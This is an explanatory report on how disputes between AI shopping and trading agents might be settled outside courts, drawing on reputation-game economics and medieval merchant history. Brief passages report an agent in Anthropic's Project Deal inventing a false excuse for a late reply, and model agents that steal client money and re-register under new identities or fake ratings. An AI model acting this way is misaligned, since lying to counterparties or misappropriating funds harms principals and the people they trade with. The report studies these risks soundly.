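# Private dispute resolution between AI agents acting for different principals

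## What a dispute between two AI agents is, and who can decide it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by ordering goods, paying for them or negotiating a price. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who bears the gains and losses. By 2026, firms and consumers had begun to let agents buy and sell for them, often on a platform, which is a firm or system that the two sides use to meet, pay or exchange messages, and that can block or charge its users. Private dispute resolution means settling disputes over these deals through a body other than a state court, such as the platform itself, a payment network or an arbitrator.

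Most of these agents run on large language models. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result, and repeats. The principal may write one instruction at the start, which the agent then interprets each time it goes through the loop. Many disputes start with a difference between what the principal meant and how the agent interpreted it, which Reid and colleagues call the specification-execution gap.

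If a firm's purchasing agent and accounting agent produce conflicting records of an invoice, a manager can look at both, decide, and reverse the entry, because the firm has authority over everything involved. Agents with different principals have no common superior. A buyer and a seller have opposing interests in the price, and neither can order the other to return money. If they have accepted common rules, as traders on a marketplace do, a third party can decide the dispute as far as those rules allow. On the open internet, they may share no rules.

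Strictly speaking, a dispute between two AI agents is a dispute between their principals about what the agents did. An agent has no legal standing and no money of its own to lose, so any remedy has to reach a person or a firm. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents cannot be sued and face no meaningful consequence beyond termination for breaking a contract.

Trade through AI agents was growing quickly in late 2026 but was still tiny. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on the company's network in the days around Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. But Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million of agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in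 payments of all kinds it recorded over the same days a year earlier. Most of these deals also had an agent on only one side, since 80% of the agent orders Forter counted in the week of Black Friday went through shops' ordinary web pages.

Trade with agents on both sides was rarer still. The clearest example is Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they would sell and buy. Their agents then haggled with each other for a week, with no human approving any deal. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners exchanged the goods. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the card network launched a service for agents to complete transactions among themselves. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*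 (2026) also reported that the cryptocurrency exchange had announced a marketplace where agents hire one another. But when Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that firms seldom connected agents to each other on purpose. Nearly all experience with disputes therefore comes from trade in which at least one side was human.

### The $600 customer list

For example, a small firm's owner might tell its purchasing agent to buy a clean customer list. The agent finds a data seller whose agent offers one for $600. The buyer's agent asks for a "clean" list and the seller's agent agrees, but no one defines "clean". The firm pays, and the list arrives on time with duplicates making up 8% of its entries.

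The owner thinks a clean list has no duplicates. The seller may say that in its trade a clean list has had its dead addresses removed, and that a few repeats are normal. Both readings are plausible. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and note that it persists even when agents exchange standard forms instead of free text, since a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in two firms. Each agent proceeds on its own reading, so nothing looks wrong until the goods arrive.

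The remedy is uncertain too. If duplicates are worthless entries, the buyer has lost 8% of $600, which is $48. If the owner would never have bought such a list, a full refund may be fair. If the seller's reading is right, the buyer gets nothing.

Small changes to the case produce quite different disputes. If the list never arrives, a record of the file transfer should settle the matter, provided both sides accept the record. Often, though, each firm has only its own log. The seller's may show that the file was sent while the buyer's shows that nothing arrived, with no shared record to connect them. If each party signs its records cryptographically, later tampering can be detected, but, as Reid and colleagues point out, a signature does not prove that the recorded action took place. It shows only that the signer claimed it did. A log is more useful for resolving non-delivery disputes if both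 sides share it or a third party keeps it.

Suppose instead that the list arrives and half of its email addresses are dead. This is a dispute about quality, and a program can test the addresses and count the failures. If the deal set a limit, such as no more than 2% dead, the count settles the dispute. Otherwise, somebody who knows the trade has to judge what a buyer could reasonably expect for $600. The quality of some purchases, such as a logo, can't be measured by counting.

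Or suppose that the owner had capped spending at $400 and the agent paid $600 anyway. If the cap is in a mandate, a signed record of what a principal authorised an agent to do, then comparing the two numbers is enough to show the breach. It is harder to judge a case where the limit changes during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises partway through several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the beginning, and closes the deal above the new limit. Good logs would show the order of events to the second, but they would not settle whether the loss should fall on the buyer, whose own system failed to pass on the change, or on the seller, who may already have set stock aside in good faith. In the study's example, the company is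 left to use the marketplace's dispute process.

The original $600 case is the hardest to settle from a log, which can preserve every message and still contain no answer, because both sides agreed to the word "clean" without defining it. Disputes of this kind need not involve any fault by the seller. In the experiment at Anthropic, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had the money and permission to buy it, and the seller delivered what it had promised. This was an authorised but wrong purchase, one within the agent's spending authority that does not match what the principal wanted. If the employee had minded, his complaint would have been against whoever supplied the agent, or against his own vague instructions. In the $600 case, the owner passed the word "clean" to the agent, which passed it to the seller, and an adjudicator would have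 to work out at which step the misunderstanding arose.

*The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, published in April 2026 by the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, puts four questions at the centre of such disputes: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed, and what authority the principal granted. Good records can help a great deal to answer all four. But even complete answers would not resolve the dispute for the owner of the $600 list, because they would establish that the parties agreed on a "clean" list and not whether this list was clean.

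### Why courts seldom help

A court could decide any of these cases, but suing is rarely worth the cost. A few hours of a lawyer's time would use up the $600, and most agent purchases are smaller. On Forter's network, 72% of agent orders came to less than $200 and only 4% to more than $1,000. Small-claims courts are cheaper, but the claimant must still know whom to sue and where. If the data seller is in another country, a judgment at home may be worthless. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* raises the possibility that nobody will be able to explain what an agent agreed to, on whose authority, or under which jurisdiction.

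Speed and volume make things worse. Two agents can close a deal in minutes, and some payments, such as those in stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency), may be impossible to reverse. The money may be gone by the time a court rules. In a July 2026 podcast from Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on financial law, Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman discussed how one error can repeat across thousands or even millions of automated deals. They expect class actions, in which many people with the same small claim sue together. That would give courts a role where one fault has hurt everybody in the same way, but it would do little for a buyer whose dispute is about one word in one deal. McCormack's organisation sells arbitration and stands to gain if traders turn away from courts, but her view does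 not affect whether a $600 claim is worth taking to court.

What remains is a set of private alternatives:

- Reputation: the buyer adds to a public record of the seller's conduct, and future customers can stay away.
- Escrow: a third party holds the $600 until the list meets the agreed condition.
- Platform decision: the marketplace reads the messages, orders a refund or refuses one, and can block whoever ignores the ruling.
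- Chargeback: the buyer's bank reverses the card payment under the card network's rules.
- Arbitration: a private decision-maker, whom the parties agreed to in their contract, gives a ruling that a court will usually enforce.

Platform decisions, chargebacks and arbitration all involve adjudication, in which a third party decides who is right and what is owed. Escrow can sometimes work without it. *The Agent Economy* describes a version in which a program on a blockchain holds the payment, checks a cryptographic proof that the work is complete, and releases the money. In its example, one agent hires another to run a computation, which suits this method because software can verify the proof. No comparable proof exists that a dataset is "clean", so a program that checked only whether the file had arrived would pay the data seller in full even though the file contained duplicates.

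### What a private body has to do

A private body can stand in for a court only if it finds the facts, decides impartially, ensures its rulings are followed, and is open to correction itself.

Finding the facts can be hard because the agents keep separate logs and firms have good reasons to keep some information out of a shared one. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records shared between agents of different organisations, works through a commercial case in which confidentiality between the parties determines what the record can contain. In the $600 case, the owner would not want the seller to read his agent's spending limit, but an adjudicator needs that limit to decide a dispute about authority. The adjudicator cannot simply rely on what the agents say, either. During the experiment at Anthropic, one agent excused a late reply by saying that it had been busy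 moving into a new home, which the model had made up. An agent's account of a deal may be just as fluent and false, so someone has to check it against other records.

Whoever decides a dispute may have a financial reason to favour one side. A platform that takes a cut of every sale loses money when it orders refunds, and it may be reluctant to annoy a seller who brings in thousands of orders. The supplier of an agent can have a similar stake. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of its free shopping agent, Muse, with fees on the purchases it completes. If a company in that position also ruled on complaints about those purchases, its rulings would affect its own income. The data seller may also be a repeat player, a party that uses the same dispute system many times, while the small firm appears once. An arbitration provider that depends on repeat business has a reason to keep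 the seller happy, though it may not act on it. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, expects AI judges to spread sooner in this setting, where a company's standard contract sends disputes to private arbitration, than in public courts.

A body can enforce its ruling only if it controls something the loser values. That can be the money itself, as in escrow, or access to future customers, as on a marketplace the seller depends on. Punishing the agent achieves little, because its principal can start another from the same specification. Reputation has the same weakness where new identities are easy to get. Reid and colleagues note that an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity unless identities persist.

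The last requirement is correction, because any decider makes mistakes and an automated one can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Correcting mistakes requires stated reasons, an appeal to someone other than the original decider, and a loser who knows that something went wrong. The experiment at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that losers will know. The company ran three simulated copies of the market alongside the real one, and in two of them it assigned people at random to a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, which is sizeable given a median price of $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike for $38. Yet participants rated the deals of both models almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7 with 4 as the balanced midpoint. A system that acts only on complaints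 will miss losses that people don't notice. However, the participants were Anthropic staff trading spare belongings with colleagues, and people may watch larger sums more closely. A poor bargain is also not in itself grounds for a claim.

Each of these safeguards costs money, and the sum in dispute limits what anyone will spend on them. A hearing with expert evidence and an appeal is not worth paying for in a dispute over $600, let alone over $48 worth of duplicates. The requirements also conflict. If the escrow holder keeps the $600 until the appeal is over, an honest seller has to wait for its money, but if the holder pays the seller at once, a buyer who wins the appeal may be unable to recover the money.

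## Economic models of enforcement without courts

Reputation scores, platform bans and records of unpaid awards all depend on the threat that a trader who cheats will lose future business. Economists have worked out when this threat is strong enough to keep self-interested traders honest without a court.

### What future trade is worth

Suppose a data seller makes one deal a month and earns $10 on each honest one. It could make an extra $60 once by delivering junk. Let g be this one-time gain, c the profit on an honest deal, and p the probability that future partners learn of the cheating and refuse to deal. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar due next month. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the seller may leave the market anyway.

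If partners do learn, the seller loses c in every later month. Today that loss is worth c·d + c·d² + c·d³ and so on, which adds up to c·d/(1 − d). Honesty therefore pays as long as

g ≤ p·c·d/(1 − d).

With d at 0.9, the seller's future trade is worth 10 × 0.9/0.1 = $90. The risk of losing it offsets a $60 gain only if p, the chance of discovery, is at least two thirds. If d falls below 6/7, or about 0.86, future trade is worth less than $60, and even certain discovery will not deter the seller.

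When two firms deal only with each other, p is high, because the victim always knows and can walk away. Among strangers, p depends on whether victims report cheating and whether later partners check for reports. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models both extremes as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. With the seller's figures, two honest traders earn $10 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns $70 while the partner loses, say, $60, and two cheats earn nothing.

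If all traders know how the others have behaved, they can stay honest even if no two of them ever meet twice. A cheat's next partner punishes it by cheating, and any trader that fails to punish a cheat is punished the same way. With the figures above, this works when d is at least 6/7. If traders instead know only their own past deals and never meet the same partner again, p is zero and every trader cheats at every opportunity, however much it values the future.

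### A judge who cannot collect

Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge. They had in mind the law merchant, the commercial rules that private judges applied in medieval Europe, and the fairs of Champagne in France, though Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) dispute that the fairs worked this way. Their judge keeps records and decides disputes but has no police. Each deal goes through six steps:

1. Before trading, each party may pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid awards.
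2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may appeal to the judge at its own expense, but only if it made a query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force it.
6. The judge records any unpaid award permanently and reports it to whoever asks next.

Traders with clean records make the query, deal honestly with each other, appeal if a partner cheats, and pay any award against them. They refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid award. Milgrom and colleagues ask when nobody could gain by departing from this pattern. Write Q for the cost of a query, A for the cost of an appeal, J for the award, and f(J) for what paying it costs the cheat, which exceeds J if some value gets lost in the transfer. In the notation used so far, their condition is

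(c − Q)·d/(1 − d) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of g and f(A).

A cheat will pay an award only if the payment is no more than the value of the future trade it would otherwise lose. The award must be at least as large as the cheat's gain from cheating, and it must also cover the victim's expense in appealing. If it doesn't cover that expense, victims won't appeal and the cheat's record will stay clean.

Querying a partner's record mostly benefits other traders, by making cheats easier to exclude, so a trader would otherwise have little reason to do it. The rules therefore let a trader appeal only if it has made the query. A trader who skips the query has no remedy, and its partner, knowing this, will cheat.

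The hardest case in the paper's table of examples has the same proportions as the data seller's. The query costs $3.33, a third of the profit on an honest deal. An appeal costs $30, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. For the victim to recover the cost of the appeal, the award must therefore cost the cheat $60. After query costs, the seller's future trade is worth $6.67 × 9 = $60, so honest trade is only just sustainable.

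In this example, deterrence without a judge failed once more than a third of cheating went unnoticed, while deterrence with a judge fails once information costs more than a third of the profit. Milgrom and colleagues argue that state enforcement was valuable chiefly because it saved traders this expense, because a state that can seize property does not need traders to keep checking one another. By this reasoning, courts should have a smaller advantage for software agents, since a lookup may cost them a fraction of a cent. Appeals to the judge are less likely to become that cheap, so small losses may still go unreported.

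The model also assumes that the judge never gets the facts wrong. Suppose instead that the judge rules against 90% of cheats but also against 10% of honest traders. Cheating then raises the chance of having to pay by only 80 percentage points, so the award has to cost the cheat $60/0.8 = $75 to deter it. The seller would pay at most $60 to stay in the market, so it would refuse to pay the award, and the system would break down. The model doesn't cover a dispute like the one over the "clean" list either, because every trader in the model knows whether it is being honest.

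### What keeps the judge honest

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a corrupt judge, who threatens to report a clean trader as a defaulter unless the trader pays a bribe. The trader can't warn others, but it can refuse. Traders expect that anyone who pays once will be asked, before every later deal, for everything that deal could yield. A trader who pays therefore expects no further gains from the market, and does best to cheat its current partner, ignore the award and leave, which earns c + g − Q, less the bribe. A trader who refuses misses one deal but keeps its future trade, worth (c − Q)·d/(1 − d). If refusing is worth more even when the bribe is tiny, traders always refuse, and a judge who asks for a bribe gains nothing and loses a query fee.

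The data seller fails this test. It would get $60 by refusing the bribe demand, or $66.67 minus the bribe by paying it, committing one last fraud and leaving, so it would pay any bribe under $6.67. It would refuse every demand only if the query cost it $2.50 or less, instead of $3.33. In this example, keeping the judge honest therefore requires a wider profit margin than keeping the traders honest.

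Milgrom and colleagues consider a different bribe harder to prevent, and they offer no solution to it. A trader with an unpaid award pays the judge to hide it, cheats the next partner, and shares the proceeds with the judge. The partner doesn't know the award existed.

Their traders are also all alike, so the model leaves out any temptation to favour repeat players.

### When the host breaks its promises

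The ruler of a medieval trading city could also harm foreign merchants, by seizing their goods or by failing to protect them in order to save money. The economist Avner Greif modeled this problem with Milgrom and Weingast in 1994, and the model appears again in his chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. In the model, the guild disciplines the ruler who hosts the trade rather than policing merchants' dealings with each other.

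A platform that hosts AI agents and judges their disputes is in roughly the same position as the ruler. It takes a fee on each sale, it has promised fair treatment, and it can save money by deciding disputes carelessly. Suppose x sellers on a platform generate x(2,000 − x) dollars of trade a month. Each new seller adds less trade than the one before, because sellers increasingly take customers from one another. Trade peaks at $1 million a month with 1,000 sellers. The platform charges 10% of trade and spends 5% on its services, including fair decisions, which leaves it $50,000 a month at that peak.

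If the platform shortchanges one seller, it saves $50 and the seller leaves in protest. The other 999 sellers pick up nearly all of that seller's customers and still do $999,999 of trade. The platform loses five cents a month, worth 45 cents in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Greif proves more generally that, at the volume that maximises total trade, the last trader is worth nothing to the host, so a host who fears only the departure of those it cheats will cheat some of them.

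Victims telling their friends does surprisingly little to deter cheating. If ten sellers leave because one was cheated, the platform loses $5 a month, worth $45 today, which is less than the $50 it saved. In Greif's version, which has a very large number of very small traders, no fixed number of friends per victim is enough.

Under a complete embargo, the host loses its average profit on every trader, not just the profit on the last one. The platform would lose $50,000 a month, a loss with a present value of $450,000, while shortchanging every seller for a month would save it only $50,000. In general, with a fee rate t and a service cost s, an embargo deters the host if s ≤ (t − s)·d/(1 − d). A platform that charged 5.5% for services costing 5% would not be deterred, because the right-hand side would be only 4.5%.

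The embargo is hard to sustain. Once most sellers have left, each one who stays is valuable to the platform again, so the platform has good reason to treat embargo breakers well. Sellers who know this will drift back. In the example, Greif's condition implies that up to 941 sellers could trade safely during an embargo, protected only by the threat of leaving individually. An embargo with that many sellers still trading would cost the platform about $1,570 in total, enough to deter it from shortchanging 31 sellers at once but not 32. Greif concludes that a guild may need the power to force its own members to comply.

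von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, argue that the guild could manage without coercion if it demanded compensation for the victims before trade resumed. In their model this demand makes it best for the ruler to cheat any embargo breaker and to settle with the guild at the first opportunity. Merchants expect this and stay away of their own accord. Applied to a platform, the argument means that users would not need power over each other, but would still need to make a common demand.

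They would also need to know that something was wrong, and each seller sees only its own disputes, not those of the other 999. In Greif's model the guild automatically learns of abuses and announces an embargo, and he sets aside how merchants control the guild's officers. The model does give a platform one reason to welcome such a body. Rulers often granted foreign merchants the right to organise, and Greif argues that this was because a ruler's promises were more believable when the merchants could punish him, which attracted more trade.

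### The price of a new identity

The model so far assumes that a trader that loses its reputation cannot get a new one. Suppose instead that the data seller can open a new account for $15, and that buyers treat new accounts the same as old ones. Getting caught then costs the seller $15 instead of $90. Even if every buyer hears of the fraud at once, the seller comes out $45 ahead. It can repeat the fraud every month and earn $55 a month, compared with $10 for an honest seller.

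*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models online trade as a game in which strangers meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Some players leave each period and newcomers replace them. If names were permanent, punishing whoever cheated last time would be enough to sustain cooperation. Because names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

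Treating newcomers badly deters cheats from starting over under new names. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues," established players sometimes take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it because they will become established players themselves. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again. The data seller's $15 fee falls $45 short of deterring the fraud. If new accounts made no profit for their first seven months, a restart would cost the seller about $62, just enough to deter the fraud if discovery is certain.

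Honest newcomers pay the dues too. A new seller welcomed immediately could expect trade worth $100 in present value, but the fee and seven lean months reduce that to about $33. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does substantially better in a large market where people make occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, the players could threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheated. But in a large market someone is always making a mistake, so that threat would end trade almost at once. In their game, the dues reduce the total value of trade by about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each period, and by about 14% if a quarter do.

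They consider alternatives, including an entry fee and a bond. The fee works in principle, but the data seller would face one of at least $60, which a firm planning only five deals at $10 each would never pay. If users differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter the rich may shut out the poor. A bond that users forfeit for cheating would again require a judge to decide who cheated.

The third alternative is what Friedman and Resnick call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one special name per marketplace. Users can still take ordinary names, but others distrust anyone who does, so honest traders choose the permanent one. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without learning which person holds it. A trader who cheats then loses its whole future in that market, newcomers don't have to pay dues, and nobody has to reveal who they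 are.

Reid and colleagues propose a similar but less private identity system for AI agents. It would tie each agent to a verified principal, so that others could see when several agents belong to the same one. This also addresses the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities that vouch for each other. In their example, an agent builds a false record this way until another agent checks its references and goes ahead with a deal.

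A new reputation costs far less than $15 in the open registries that agents use now. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent and rate others. By mid-May 2026, the registries on three blockchains held 173,473 agent identities. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation ranged from about 0.25 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second wallet.

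Many users seem to have faked reviews of agents. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes, depending on the blockchain. When they removed those reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base, the blockchain with the most feedback, had no valid rating left. They also found no significant correlation between the same agent's scores on different blockchains. This is relevant to a limitation that Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge in their model. The model covers a single trading centre, so it leaves open the possibility that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to Champagne in good standing.

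One remedy is to count only ratings that cost money to produce. *Anduin* (2026) describes a rating system built from payments that agents have already settled on a blockchain, which makes it expensive to maintain many fake customers. The system requires no deposits or credentials. But a payment record shows only that money changed hands, and a buyer may have paid in full for a list they were unhappy with.

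### Where AI agents depart from the models

The models describe a trader who is a single individual with one name. A principal can run a hundred copies of an agent under one reputable name and have each cheat a different buyer before the first complaint arrives. At $60 each, the data seller would gain $6,000 and still lose only $90 of future trade. A marketplace can prevent this by limiting how much unsettled business a name may have at one time. For the data seller, the limit would be one deal.

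A good reputation can make theft more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this for AI agents that can take their clients' money and restart under a new name. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee, can take everything it handles, and needs $200 to restart. While it handles $200 a month, theft brings it nothing after the restart, and honest work brings $10. Once its reputation attracts $1,000 a month, theft brings $800 and honest work $50. Stealing would also lose the agent future business, which may or may not be worth more than the $750 difference.

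Gatta and colleagues examine a further safeguard, a stake that the agent deposits and forfeits if it cheats. In this example, a stake of about $765 would make theft and honesty equally profitable, counting only the current month's figures. But if tying up money costs 2% a month, the stake costs an honest agent about $15 of its $50 fee. As with a bond, somebody also has to establish that the agent cheated.

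Agents' patience could strengthen or weaken enforcement. An agent that trades every few minutes has a discount factor very close to 1 between deals. At 0.999, the data seller's future trade would be worth $9,990, and a 0.6% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a $60 fraud. An agent that exists for one purchase has no future trade to lose. Agents also may not weigh these sums as the economic models assume. A language model trained to finish tasks may stay honest when cheating pays, or cheat when it doesn't, and only experiments can show which.

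The agent behind a name can change, too. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that existing reputation schemes assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with cases where the code behind them is replaced. A seller might earn a good record with one model and then switch to a cheaper one that makes more mistakes. Buyers would keep trusting the old record until enough of them had complained.

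Finally, traders in these economic models all act independently, but a few companies supply the AI models behind many agents. Such a supplier might serve as the guild that platform users lack. If one supplier could move 400 of the 1,000 sellers in the earlier example to another platform, the host would lose about $72,000 in value from their trade over time, more than the $50,000 it could save by shortchanging every seller for a month. The supplier could see a pattern of bad rulings that no single user could, and act on it without persuading anyone to join an embargo. The supplier probably would not act if it shared in the platform's fees or ran the platform itself. Dependence on one supplier also means that a fault in its model can produce the same bad deal under hundreds of names, and excluding one name would not stop the others.

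## Historical records of merchant guilds, fairs and trade associations

The economic models show that the threat of lost trade could keep merchants honest without a court, but historians disagree about whether it ever did. Economists have relied mostly on two medieval cases, a group of Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean and the fairs of Champagne. The American diamond and cotton trades, which still ran their own tribunals in the late twentieth century, are easier to study.

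### What the records contain

The evidence on the Mediterranean traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The congregation kept any papers that might contain the name of God. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif counts 818 published documents about known traders. Most are letters between merchants and their agents, and only 26 are court documents. Nobody deposited them systematically, so no trader's correspondence is complete.

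Historians of the Champagne fairs have charters, tax accounts, notaries' registers and appeals to higher courts, many of them produced by rulers, towns and churches. Merchants who settled a quarrel between themselves left no record, so these sources probably make officials' role look larger than it was. For the diamond and cotton trades, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein could read the trade associations' rules and ask traders how they settled disputes.

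*Norms & Law* (2012), a law review article, notes that research on private legal systems consists mainly of case studies of industry groups. A case study can show how a method worked in one place, but not how often it fails, because scholars seldom study groups whose private enforcement collapsed early. Counting disputes doesn't help much either because, as Greif points out, a court may hear few cases if it deters cheating or if it is too weak for anyone to bother suing.

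### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa. One of them might send pepper from Egypt to an agent in Sicily, who would sell it and send back the proceeds. The agent could keep the money or report a lower price than he had received, and the merchant was too far away to check.

In work published from 1989 onward, including *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), Greif argued that the Maghribi traders formed a coalition whose members mostly hired each other as agents, shared news of misconduct, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member.

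Greif argues that merchants have a self-interested reason to boycott an agent who cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future trade to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer. Nobody therefore has to punish merchants who don't join the boycott. The argument holds only if merchants expect the boycott to hold, hear about the cheating, and can replace an agent without much expense.

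In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. The traders also used courts, much as European merchants did.

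Greif's reply goes through the disputed letters one at a time. In one case, Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi merchant's money, and traders who had lost nothing cut their ties with him. Edwards and Ogilvie answered that the accusation came up in a court of law, so the damage to his reputation merely supplemented a legal process. Greif says the word they read as "court", *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. He also cites the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network afterwards. If she is right, the case supports Greif on enforcement but also shows a serious weakness in this kind of enforcement, because the boycott kept hurting Abun after he had answered the charge and nobody could call it off.

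In another case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat named Ya'qub accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yahya money then withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie see a legal system at work because Ya'qub went to the Jewish court, but he had already appealed to it several times without result and now threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. The leader of North Africa's Jews gave Yahya some comfort by telling him that Ya'qub had made such accusations before. Accusers had reputations too, which gave the traders some protection against false complaints.

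A third dispute concerns Khalluf, an agent in Palermo who sold another merchant's pepper cheaply and later sold his own at a better price. He shared the gain with him, although the law did not require it. Greif thinks Khalluf was protecting his name among the other traders, since he already planned to deal less with this merchant. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership smoothly, and the letter fits either reading.

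Greif is more convincing about Abun and Yahya, where traders clearly punished a man for what he had supposedly done to somebody else. But a few letters cannot show how reliably traders did this, or how many cheats found another employer.

Greif counts at most six court papers about trade disputes among the 745 documents in the main published collection from the Geniza. He also found 13 court cases over the estates of agents who had died abroad and only six over agents' conduct, even though a merchant hired agents many times and left only one estate. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the Geniza is a biased sample, because Muslim courts used Arabic script and the congregation had less reason to keep papers written in it. Greif answers that many legal papers survive in both Hebrew and Arabic script. The leading merchant of the later eleventh century used both Jewish and Muslim courts over estates,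 but no record shows him suing an agent.

The Jewish court's limited powers are better evidence that courts were weak than the rarity of lawsuits, which by Greif's own reasoning does not prove it. The court could not force anyone to stand trial, and it awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments. One merchant formed a partnership, waited about ten years for an account from his partner, and went to court only when he heard that the partner was in Fustat. About three quarters of the traders' agency arrangements were "formal friendships", in which each man handled the other's goods without pay. These gave a merchant the least legal protection of the arrangements available to the traders.

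The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that the traders had courts to go to. Greif accepts that the courts publicised misconduct, helped to define it, and settled debts that documents could prove. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation among associates helped to enforce agreements. The two sides still disagree about whether courts or reputation mattered more, and about whether the Maghribis differed from European merchants.

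### The Champagne fairs

Champagne was a county east of Paris that its counts ruled almost independently of France until 1285. Four of its towns held six fairs a year between them, each lasting about six weeks. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth and wool there, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries.

In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find no private judge at the fairs like the one in the model by Milgrom and colleagues. By the 1170s the counts had appointed fair-wardens, who came to hold a court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could fine people, imprison them and seize their goods. Losers could appeal to the count's higher court and, after 1285, to the king's court in Paris. The city of Milan appealed to the king's court in 1296 when the wardens banned its merchants.

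Merchants also had several courts to choose from. At Provins, the count's provost heard cases in a lodge on the fairground, and the town's mayor judged in another lodge beside it. For the first seven days of the autumn fair, a priory took over from both. The priory's court was known among merchants for quick judgments and low fees, and it had so much business that it customarily sat until midnight on its last day. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave each court a reason to judge impartially. It could also have given the courts a reason to please whoever chose them, which in private arbitration is often the firm that writes the contract.

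From about 1260, if a debtor had gone home, the wardens would write to the authorities there and ask them to make him pay or send him back. After at least three letters, they could threaten a fair-ban, which shut out all merchants under that authority. In 1299, for example, they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor investigated and decided that the man owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence, because London's court had refused to act. Edwards and Ogilvie show that public officials ran this procedure and that the merchants' own associations had no part in it, whereas Greif had taken the fairs as an example of merchant communities disciplining each other through collective reprisals.

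The bans worked unevenly. In one case Florence delayed the wardens for four years, at one point saying it was too busy. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. Edwards and Ogilvie found no ban over an ordinary commercial debt before 1260, by which time the fairs had flourished for eighty years.

Edwards and Ogilvie think merchants paid in those years because they feared both force and the loss of trade. A defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and most merchants had more to gain by coming back. Traders in the repeated-trade models make the same comparison, but at the fairs defaulters stayed away for fear of arrest rather than because of a bad record. Edwards and Ogilvie also think it very likely that informal, reputation-based enforcement existed. Their evidence removes the model's best-known historical example, but it doesn't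 affect the model's arithmetic, which concerns what a judge who can't use force would need.

### What merchant guilds were for

A merchant guild was an association of traders, usually from one town, that often held special rights at home or abroad. Some economists see guilds as a source of safety because they could call an embargo against an abusive ruler. Ogilvie's 2011 book on merchant guilds argues instead that guilds paid rulers for exclusive rights and used those rights to keep out competitors and raise prices. In her view, this benefited members and rulers at the expense of customers and excluded traders, and a ruler who wanted safe trade could provide it for everybody.

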